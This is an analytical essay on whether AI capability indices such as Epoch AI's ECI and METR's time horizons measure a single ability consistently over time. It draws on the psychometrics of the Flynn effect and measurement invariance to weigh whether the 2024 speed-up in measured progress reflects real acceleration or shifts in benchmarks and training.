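Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In *Domain-specific ECI*, it warns that they can't be used to compare growth between domains, because the method makes them all rise at the pace of the general index. Each one fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their scores on the general index. If models had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software engineering between those two releases, both indices would still show a gain of 20 points. The indices can show that a particular model is unusually good at mathematics, or that one developer has caught up in it.

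Time horizons are more suitable because an hour of skilled work is the same unit in every domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure from software to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks for which human completion times could be found or estimated. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming had reached 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

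Models in early 2025 were thus very uneven relative to people, but growth was even enough that a single rate would have described both domains fairly well. A 50-fold gap in horizons is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years if horizons double every four months. METR also put computer use about two years behind.

Self-driving has progressed more slowly, with the horizon for Tesla's system doubling only about every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold, so the ratio between them grows 28-fold. However, METR used a different method for driving, and Tesla's system is not a general language model, so the comparison shows uneven progress across AI as a field but not within any one model.

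Cybersecurity has several newer estimates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A later edition reported a faster trend for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete. Not counting Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

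| Domain | Source and period | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | METR, to early 2025 | About 3 months | 16-fold |
| Software | METR's results since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, before Claude Mythos | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 5.3- to 7.6-fold |
| Cybersecurity | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
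| Cybersecurity | Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Self-driving | METR, to early 2025 | About 20 months | 1.5-fold |

When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year would correspond to a doubling every 4.3 months. That is close to the rate for software but far from the rate for driving, so the general index is a better guide to growth in some domains than in others.

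The table also shows that the choice of period can matter as much as the choice of domain. Lyptus Research's two figures for cybersecurity differ from each other by more than its recent figure differs from METR's figure for software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in only three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Anyone comparing two domains therefore needs estimates for the same years, preferably from the same models.

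A time horizon makes no sense for some kinds of task. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this slight decline would put its horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, but that figure is a poor measure of its ability because a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder. Many of METR's other estimates are also rough. Where it had only a model's total score on a benchmark, it had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software.

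These domains also do not represent work in general. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its study of domains barely covered the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for domains where AI is about to improve. If so, an average of the measured growth rates is too high for unmeasured tasks.

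## Measurement invariance and the Flynn effect

Even when one growth rate fits several domains well, it describes the growth of general ability only if the tests keep measuring the same thing as scores rise. Psychologists have argued over this problem since the 1980s. Average scores on human intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century, and it was unclear whether people had become more intelligent or only better at some of the tests.

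### The equation behind a fair comparison

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if people of equal ability can expect equal scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups might be two countries, or the eighteen-year-olds of 1960 and those of 2000. They may differ in ability. Invariance only rules out differences in score that come from something else. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, describe the usual way to check for it, which treats a person's score on each subtest as

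score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how many points one more unit of ability adds. The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, and researchers can set that zero at, say, the first group's average. The error covers random mistakes and any skill specific to the subtest, and it averages zero. Standardising the scores removes the intercept, so studies of the correlations between AI benchmarks can't check the intercept.

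Researchers test for invariance in stages, each of which adds a restriction to the ones before.

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What happens if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which subtests depend on which factors | The scores reflect different abilities |
| Weak | The loadings | A unit of ability is worth more points in one group, so the bias depends on how able a person is |
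| Strong | The intercepts | People of equal ability score higher in one group |
| Strict | The variances of the errors | A score is a more precise guide to ability in one group |

At each stage, researchers fit the equation with and without the new restriction. If the restricted version fits clearly worse, they reject that level of invariance.

Comparing average ability requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Errors cancel out in an average, so if the loadings are equal,

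difference in average score = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in average ability

Separating the two terms on the right requires several subtests, because a rise in ability raises each subtest's average in proportion to its loading. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 10, 8 and 5 points, and average ability rises by half a unit. The subtest averages should then rise by 5, 4 and 2.5 points. If they instead rise by 5, 4 and 12, the third subtest has gained 9.5 points more than the rise in ability explains, and the analysis attributes those points to that subtest's intercept.

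The method cannot distinguish a rise in ability from a case where every subtest becomes easier in exact proportion to its loading, because both change the scores in the same way.

### A composite that rises while ability stays the same

Suppose an intelligence test has two subtests, A and B, each with an intercept of 100 and a loading of 12, and the composite score is the average of the two. Between two years of testing, schools start teaching puzzles like those in B. This makes B 10 points easier for everyone and changes nothing else.

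| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 0 | 0 |
| Average on subtest A | 100 | 100 |
| Average on subtest B | 100 | 110 |
| Composite | 100 | 105 |

The composite rises by 5 points although nobody has become more able. The loadings and the correlation between the subtests stay the same. A researcher who looked only at correlations would find the same general factor in both years and might report that it had grown by 5 points.

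If a rise in ability had produced the whole gain, scores on both subtests would have risen by 5 points. Gains of 10 and 0 rule that out, but a researcher can't tell from them which subtest changed. Ability might have risen by ten twelfths of a unit, enough to add 10 points to both, while subtest A became 10 points harder. To decide between these explanations, a researcher needs more subtests and must assume that at least some kept the same intercept.

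Psychologists often skip this check. Wicherts reviewed 110 studies of invariance from 2005 and found that only 27 had tested the intercepts. Skipping it can change the conclusion. One team found equal loadings on a Dutch children's intelligence test and concluded that the test had little bias against the children of immigrants. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the results with intercepts included and found quite severe bias.

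### Three points a decade

The rise in average test scores is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. He used two methods. The first compares the same people's scores on old and new versions of an intelligence test. Publishers periodically re-standardise a test so that the average in a new sample is 100 again. If performance rises by 3 points a decade, people who average 100 on a newly standardised version should average about 106 on one standardised 20 years earlier. The second method compares the scores of successive generations on the same version. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) point out in *To g or Not to g?* that the first method is vulnerable to differences between the versions, and the second to changes in who takes the test.

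*The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that put the gain in test scores at about three points a decade over the past century. The gain varied by type of test and by period. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports that from 1909 to 2013 scores rose by about 35 points on tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but by about 25 on tests of crystallised intelligence (the use of acquired knowledge), and that periods of rapid gain alternated with slower ones. More recently the trend has reversed in some places. One review found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

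The gains also differed between subtests. In Flynn's account, recent generations did little better than earlier ones at vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, but much better at Raven's matrices and at Similarities, a subtest that asks what two things have in common. Under the equation, a rise in general ability should produce the largest gains on the subtests with the highest loadings, and these gains do not fit that pattern.

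Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite a meta-analysis that found the opposite relation, a correlation of −0.38 between a subtest's gain and its loading on the general factor. They take this as evidence that the Flynn effect does not reflect gains in general ability.

Gains can correlate negatively with loadings even when general ability has risen. Suppose that three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on general ability, which rises by half a standard deviation. That alone would raise the scores by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If practice adds another 0.20 to the second subtest and 0.50 to the third, the total gains are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and their correlation with the loadings is −0.98. A negative correlation shows that something besides general ability has changed, but finding out whether general ability changed too requires the full equation.

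### Tests of whether general ability rose

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) fitted that equation to five sets of results. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from published studies in Estonia and Denmark. Invariance between generations failed because some but not all subtests had become easier or harder for people of the same estimated ability. The change in the total score therefore could not be read as a change in the ability the test was meant to measure.

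Changes in the tests and samples between years might have caused part of the trouble. Norway has unusually good data on this, because its armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954. The test covers figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that scores rose until 1993, mainly because of the figure matrices, and that the later decline came mainly from the word and mathematics parts. They did not find that a change in the general factor explained either trend.

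What a test measures can therefore change even if the test does not. A word that every recruit knew in 1954 may be rare now, and recruits who grew up with calculators have less practice in arithmetic. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, reports that researchers have offered both explanations for the Norwegian decline. Rarer words would make the vocabulary test harder for people of the same verbal ability, whereas less practice in arithmetic would mean that a real skill had weakened. With only three subtests, however, the general factor is poorly defined, and the result depends heavily on which subtests the analysis treats as stable.

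Researchers in Austria asked instead whether the general factor itself had become weaker. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, compared 1,392 people who took the same six subtests in 2005, 2011 or 2018. From 2005 to 2018, scores rose by 0.66 to 0.91 standard deviations, depending on the subtest. These are very large gains for 13 years, and the 2005 sample was not representative in age and sex. The share of variance explained by a single factor fell from 0.908 to 0.901 and then 0.892, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared samples from 2005 and 2024 and found a larger fall, of 0.037 to 0.066, and scores again rose in every domain.

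Andrzejewski and colleagues suggest that people are becoming more specialised, and compare the total test score to a decathlon score. An athlete who concentrates on the high jump at first gains more points there than she loses in the other nine events, so her total rises. As her high jump improves more slowly, the losses elsewhere exceed the gains and her total falls, even though she has become a specialist rather than a worse athlete. Average scores in a society that rewards specialisation could rise and later fall in the same way, with weaker correlations between abilities.

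The data fit this account but don't establish it. Losses in neglected skills are part of the explanation, but scores rose on every subtest over the full period. Range restriction could also have weakened the correlations, as it could in Krakauer's AI data. In the comparison with 2024, the lowest scorers gained the most, which narrows the range of ability. The spread of verbal comprehension scores was about a third smaller in the 2018 sample than in 2005, perhaps because more people were close to full marks.

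The Austrian studies did check for invariance, but at the level of individual questions. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared the questions within each subtest between 2011 and 2018 and found that they worked the same way in both years. This supports the view that people had really become better at, for example, number series. It doesn't show that the gains on the six subtests were proportional to the subtests' loadings on a general factor, as a rise in general ability would require.

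The same limit applies to a decline in Germany. Oberleiter and colleagues analysed a figural reasoning test, in which students continue a sequence of geometric figures. Samples of 15-year-olds, 19,474 in all, took it in 2012, 2018 and 2022. Performance fell by 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade, although figural reasoning belongs to the area that gained most in the twentieth century. The 16 questions passed the test for strict invariance, so the researchers conclude that the ability itself declined.

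That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Most of the decline, 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations, occurred between 2012 and 2018, compared with less than 0.1 between 2018 and 2022. Students took the test on paper in 2012 and on a computer in the later years. An invariance test would detect it if the computer format made some questions harder than others. But it could miss a change that made all of them harder in proportion to their loadings, because that would look the same as a drop in ability.

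### A gain on the factor and gains beside it

Some studies do find a gain in the general factor. The most detailed recent one is by Giangrande and colleagues, who used a long-running study of twins in Louisville, Kentucky. Between 1957 and 1999, 1,187 children aged 7 to 15 took one or more of three successive versions of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. Because the study ran for so long and the test changed versions, the researchers could estimate both forms of the Flynn effect in the same children.

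They began with a model in which the Flynn effect acts only through general ability, so each of the 11 subtests gains in proportion to its loading on general ability. In this model, general ability rose by 3.1 IQ points a decade, very close to Flynn's original figure. Scores also fell by about 11 points in total as the two newer versions of the test, which had stricter norms, came into use.

Giangrande and colleagues then allowed each subtest in turn its own gain, in addition to its share of the general gain. Eight of the 11 subtests departed from that share. Later-born children did better than their general ability predicted on several subtests that rely little on words, such as putting pictures in order or quickly copying symbols according to a code, and worse than predicted on vocabulary and general information. The significant departures between generations ranged from 1.1 to 3.25 points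 a decade, so the largest were as big as the general gain. When the team analysed vocabulary separately, they found no significant Flynn effect.

The estimate of 3.1 points therefore needs some care, because it comes from a model that assumes proportional gains, and most of the subtests violated that assumption. The models also fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of about 0.62 against a usual standard of 0.95, partly because a single factor is too simple for this test. The study is good evidence that children's performance improved broadly, but much weaker evidence that one underlying ability produced the improvement. Giangrande and colleagues note that some earlier studies found gains in line with the general factor, but most did not.

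### What Flynn and his critics disagree about

Flynn thought the gains were real improvements in particular skills, and that they didn't have to follow the general factor to matter. He argued that people learned to put on "scientific spectacles" as society became more industrial and scientific. They got used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases, which helps with matrices and similarities tests but not much with vocabulary.

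Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, tested a precise version of this idea with puzzles in which people continue a series of letters or words. In the series a, y, b, y, c, y, d, y, every second letter is y and the others follow the alphabet, so the next letter is e. The series a, b, b, a, c, d, d, c, e, f, f is more abstract. Its letters fall into groups of four, and no letter carries over from one group to the next, so people have to use each letter's position within its group. The next letter is again e.

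Fox and Mitchum classified 60 such puzzles by how abstract they were, then compared two generations, 20 years apart, at the same age. Among people with the same overall level of ability, those from the later generation did better on the abstract puzzles. The same total therefore reflected a different mixture of skills in each generation, a violation of invariance that the theory had predicted. This result also makes the failures of invariance that other researchers found seem less likely to be accidents of particular tests.

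In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay, *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect*, the psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued that Flynn had confused averages with correlations, which stay the same when everyone gains the same amount. Average scores rose on the Similarities subtest but not on vocabulary. She argued that this can't break up the general factor, because the two subtests still correlate strongly within each generation.

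She also objected that an IQ score only compares people with others of their age. The number of correct answers has no fixed meaning, so a rise in it can't show whether general ability or something else rose. Gottfredson hoped that reaction times would help, because they are measured in milliseconds, a scale with a true zero and equal units. A long historical record of them might have settled the question.

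Both objections are sound. The first is right that uneven gains don't disprove a general factor within a generation, but a stable factor within each generation doesn't show that the factor is what rose. Gottfredson and Flynn largely agreed on this last point. She wrote that there was "no evidence that g itself has increased", and agreed that subtests with high loadings should have gained the most if it had. They disagreed about how to interpret gains outside the general factor and what caused them.

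The best evidence on the cause comes from comparing brothers. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used conscription scores for Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. The rise, the turning point and the decline all appeared in comparisons between brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so changes in which families had more children, or in who moved to the country, can't explain these trends. Environments must have changed within families. This supports Flynn's case against genetic explanations but doesn't prove his cultural explanation. Nutrition can also change between the births of two brothers, and Gottfredson thought Flynn had dismissed it too quickly.

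Critics have called gains "hollow" if they don't occur on the general factor. Giangrande and colleagues side with Flynn against this criticism. They argue that iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome and brain injuries also affect some abilities more than the general factor would predict, yet nobody dismisses the harm as hollow. They add that the general factor is a statistical summary and should not be equated with intelligence. They argue persuasively that the gains matter, but this doesn't solve the measurement problem, because a valuable improvement in several skills is not the same as growth of a stated size in one general ability.

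### What carries over to AI

A factor that ranks people within a generation need not be what rises between generations. Fox and Mitchum explain that a level of abstraction shared by nearly everyone in one generation produces no factor, yet the whole population can still come to think more abstractly over 50 years. Similarly, a skill that every AI model has produces no factor. A strong general factor among the AI models of 2026 would show that one number ranks them well, but not that the improvement since 2024 was along the same dimension.

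AI data make the problem harder in one respect. Studies usually pool models from several years, so the trend helps to define the factor whose growth researchers want to measure. With people, researchers can estimate the factor from those tested in the same year, then check whether the gains between years follow it. The Flynn effect adds 3 IQ points a decade, a fifth of the standard deviation between people, so it hardly affects the factor.

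The meaning of conscripts' scores changed between 1954 and 2020 even though the conscripts had essentially the same kind of brain. AI developers, in contrast, redesign the systems themselves. They have added lengthy reasoning before an answer, tool use and training in simulated workplaces, and each of these may help with some benchmarks far more than others. A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a particular benchmark, which can raise that benchmark's intercept far more directly than anything schools did for Raven's matrices.

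However, AI progress is much larger and broader than the Flynn effect. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scores on ARC-AGI-1's visual puzzles rose by 1.49 human standard deviations. At the Flynn effect's rate of three IQ points a decade, people would need about 75 years to gain as much. People also made little progress in vocabulary and arithmetic, whereas AI models have improved on almost every benchmark that had room for improvement. Such broad gains could not come from a few tests becoming easier for special reasons.

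Even broad gains don't establish that a single ability has grown, because in Burnham's contingent world developers would raise many intercepts together. If those gains happened to be roughly proportional to the loadings, no analysis of the scores could distinguish them from the growth of one ability.

AI researchers can give a new test to an old model if someone has kept a working copy, and the model will perform much as it would have at its release. Psychologists cannot do the same with the eighteen-year-olds of 1954. Testing old and new models under the same conditions removes the doubts about sampling and format that affect the Austrian and German comparisons.

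This method works only if the questions are hard enough that the new models miss some and easy enough that the old ones solve some. The questions should also be unpublished, because a newer model may have trained on public questions that an older one could not have seen. With such tests, researchers could estimate the loadings among models released at about the same time, then check whether the gains between 2024 and 2026 are proportional to those loadings.

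## Whether AI indices kept measuring the same ability as benchmarks changed

The clearest test case is 2024, when both the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster. Developers were changing how they trained models around then, but researchers were also changing the benchmarks. If the indices kept measuring the same ability, AI progress did speed up, but otherwise some of the measured speed-up came from the change in benchmarks.

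### How much faster, and from when

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the growth rate almost doubled on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to these 17 scores, joined at the date that gave the best fit. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

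Ho and colleagues had found a similar bend at April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast. That was just short of the twofold increase they required to call it an acceleration. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data with perfectly steady progress.

In its April 2026 comparison of four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked how well each predicted the later ones. For the three measures on which progress sped up (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

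The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions. It adds that the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect.

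The date of the bend counts against the idea that reasoning models caused it, because the first of them came out on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval. Part of the mismatch comes from requiring the two lines to meet. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the separate line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models and, if extended backwards, crosses it in early February 2024. A sudden jump in September 2024 can therefore look like a bend that began months earlier.

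Models without reasoning also sped up. In the same data, their best score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The published rate of 6 points a year is an average over a nearly flat year and a fast one. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but reasoning models probably don't explain all of the speedup.

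### A tilted axis

Gregory Lewis offers a rival explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time as a wave of new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where one would expect such models to excel. The new benchmarks may have shifted the index's single scale towards those strengths, so that what it labelled "capability" became something closer to reasoning.

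A change in the mix of tests can make an index grow faster even if no ability speeds up. Suppose that models' knowledge grows steadily by 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15, and that an index averages tests of the two. If three quarters of the tests measure knowledge before 2024 and three quarters measure reasoning afterwards, the index's growth rises from 7.5 to 12.5 points a year. The ECI is not a simple average, but new benchmarks influence it in a similar way because they are the ones that still distinguish between the best models.

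Lewis looked for traces of a tilt in the benchmarks' discrimination, which is their slope in the ECI equation. If new models improve very quickly on new benchmarks, the equation can fit the scores with higher capabilities for the models or steeper slopes for the benchmarks. A rise in score from 27% to 88% is worth 3 units of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1, 2 units with a slope of 1.5, and 1.5 units with a slope of 2. ECI estimates slopes and capabilities from the same scores, so a tilt would probably increase both.

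Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The ratio rose to about 2 without regularisation, a fitting penalty that keeps the discrimination estimates small.

Epoch AI's cross-checks loosely fit this account. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so a changing mix of tests could not have distorted its trend. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a discrimination 30–40% lower than the others, and the acceleration looks smaller than in the ECI. Lewis admits that this reading of the mathematics index may be wishful.

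The same evidence also fits a real acceleration. The new benchmarks may be more discriminating, in which case the equation allows for their steeper slopes and still estimates capability correctly. Lewis also explains the difference in slopes by noting that most of the scores come from recent models. These models do so well on old, easy benchmarks that the results hardly distinguish between them, which makes those benchmarks look less discriminating than they are.

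Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive", and the method was rough. The cut at 2024 was arbitrary, and some release dates came from web searches. The most direct test of the theory would be to refit the index using only the earlier or only the later benchmarks. Lewis did not do this because such sparse data could hide a real bend, which is a fair worry.

Ho and colleagues refit their index 100 times, each time dropping benchmarks at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. This shows that no small group of benchmarks produces the overall growth. It doesn't test whether a systematic difference between old and new benchmarks skews the growth rate, because random removal leaves roughly the same mix of old and new ones.

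### The join in METR's task suite

Lewis argues that the time horizon may share the same distortion, in which case it would not independently confirm the acceleration. METR's suite combines very short software tasks, which make up roughly the easiest quarter, with longer ones that require many steps. The best models' total score started to climb faster at about 25%, where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

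Suppose a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but by 25 points on a task that needs ten steps in a row, from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰). Steady improvement in reliability would therefore raise the total score slowly while models were mastering the short tasks and much faster once they reached the long ones. The time horizon follows the total score closely, doubling about once for every 6 percentage points, so it would start doubling faster too.

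A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve, which supports the idea that the two sets don't belong on one curve. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a single S-shaped curve of success against task length. If someone edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and drops to 50% success at a shorter task length. *How to game the METR plot* likewise argues that success declines neatly with the logarithm of task length only among the short tasks.

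*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI is nearly constant across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so it is much easier for a model to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

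The best models crossed much of that easy stretch in 2024. METR originally estimated horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May, and 39 minutes for o1, released in December. The tasks could therefore account for some of that year's rapid growth. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every four months, compared with METR's average of seven months from 2019 to early 2025. An easy stretch below 30 minutes can't explain this later growth, and if Fithian is right, each of these later doublings took more progress than those of 2024.

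METR's own revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53, and re-estimated 14 models.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

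The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the recent trend about a fifth faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. The choice of models also changed a little, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference.

Results for the newest models also depend more on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a regularisation mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

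Errors in the human completion times are less likely to have caused the acceleration. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the times. Individual horizons changed considerably, but doubling times never changed by more than 10%. The check could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

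WeirdML allows a comparison that doesn't require joining two sets of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, estimates that time horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They doubled about every 5.3 months up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and about every 4.6 months after it. Progress on this benchmark was already fast before reasoning models arrived, as Lewis's account would suggest. But GPT-4's horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 51 minutes, so the earlier doubling time could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 months.

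The evidence favours some real acceleration in software and mathematics, mainly because horizons kept growing quickly well beyond the join. It does not establish that the pace of progress almost doubled, or that general ability sped up as much as ability in these two fields. Epoch AI gives a similar warning, because developers have deliberately targeted both fields and computers can easily check the answers. Such answers suit reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results.

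### Training aimed at the benchmarks

An index can also go wrong if the benchmarks stay the same but developers train models to do well on them. Like puzzle lessons in schools, this training raises scores on the test without raising general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can lead the ECI to overestimate some models' capabilities.

Suppose that training aimed at one benchmark raises a model's score on it from 50% to 60%, and that the benchmark has a slope of 1 on the founding paper's scale. If the model had no other benchmark scores, the equation would overestimate its capability by 0.41 units, or about 10 ECI points. If it had scores on ten equally informative benchmarks and only this one was inflated, the error would be closer to 1 point. If every later model gets the same benefit, measured capability jumps once and then grows at the old rate. The measured growth rate stays too high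 only if the benefit keeps increasing or spreads to more benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues looked for this effect. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. To compare tests of similar difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine of them optimized-for and ten not. They then estimated the models' capabilities from each group separately, using one shared benchmark at a time to put both sets of estimates on the same scale.

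Models scored 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. That is about 3 ECI points, or two months of progress at the rate since 2024. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (average p-value 0.22), so the difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison is weak evidence against large distortions, but it can't exclude small ones. With only 19 benchmarks, chance could easily hide a real gap of two months. A developer can also report a score without having trained for the test. If a developer trains for a skill that benchmarks in both groups require, the comparison would miss any benefit the groups share.

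There is better evidence that developers favour whole fields. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

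Training for a field can produce a useful skill, unlike practice that helps with only one test, but it still raises some scores by more than their loadings on general ability would predict. If developers all favour mathematics and coding, and many of the new benchmarks come from those fields, training and test selection will both raise the index.

### Evidence that could settle it

The competing explanations predict different results if researchers separate the benchmarks by age and test old and new models on both groups.

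| Test | General ability sped up | The axis tilted | Developers trained for particular benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index based only on benchmarks from before 2024 | Growth speeds up | Growth speeds up less or not at all | Growth speeds up only if they trained for these benchmarks |
| Index based only on newer benchmarks, with old models included | Growth speeds up | Growth is fast throughout | Growth speeds up when the training begins |
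| New, unpublished questions on the same skills | Gains as large as on published tests | Gains as large as on published tests | Smaller gains |

These predictions apply to pure cases, and a mixture would be harder to identify. The first two tests also require benchmarks that are neither too easy for the new models nor too hard for the old ones.

Estimating the loadings separately for each period would show a tilt more directly. The axis has tilted if reasoning tests load much more heavily on the general factor among 2026 models than among 2023 models. The small rotation Krakauer found depended largely on one model, so a convincing comparison needs many models from each period, all tested on the same benchmarks.

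Old models are becoming harder to test. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new task suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some and partly because the earliest would have needed a different setup to use tools. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its estimates for the most capable models, those above 16 hours, are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

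Unpublished questions are the best check on targeted training, but they can't detect a tilt toward mathematics and coding if they cover only those subjects. A new test suite would also need tasks that developers have had less reason or opportunity to train for, including work that a computer can't easily grade.

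## Equal units and the shape of the growth curve

Even if the benchmarks of 2024 and 2026 measure the same ability, a growth rate needs equal units. A point gained at the top of the scale must represent as much capability as a point gained at the bottom.

Anyone can check that units of length are equal by laying two one-metre rods end to end and seeing that they reach exactly as far as a two-metre rod. Nobody can compare improvements in capability this way, so the claim that units of capability are equal needs other support.

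### One ranking, three growth curves

An order-preserving transformation, such as taking the logarithm of positive scores, changes the scores but keeps the models in the same order. Suppose the best model scores 1 on some index, and the best score rises by 1 in each of the next three years.

| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 | Steady |
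| 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2, 4, 8 | Speeds up |
| log₂ x | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 1, 0.6, 0.4 | Slows down |

The models rank in the same order on all three scales, and each year's best model beats the last. But whether progress is steady, accelerating or leveling off depends on the scale. We need a reason to prefer one scale before we can describe the trend.

### Where the ECI's units come from

On the ECI, the logistic link function determines how much capability a given rise in benchmark score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, as does a rise from 88% to 95%. Lewis compares this with traditional intelligence tests, which turn people's ranks into scores that follow a bell curve. In both cases, the spacing of the scores comes from the chosen curve.

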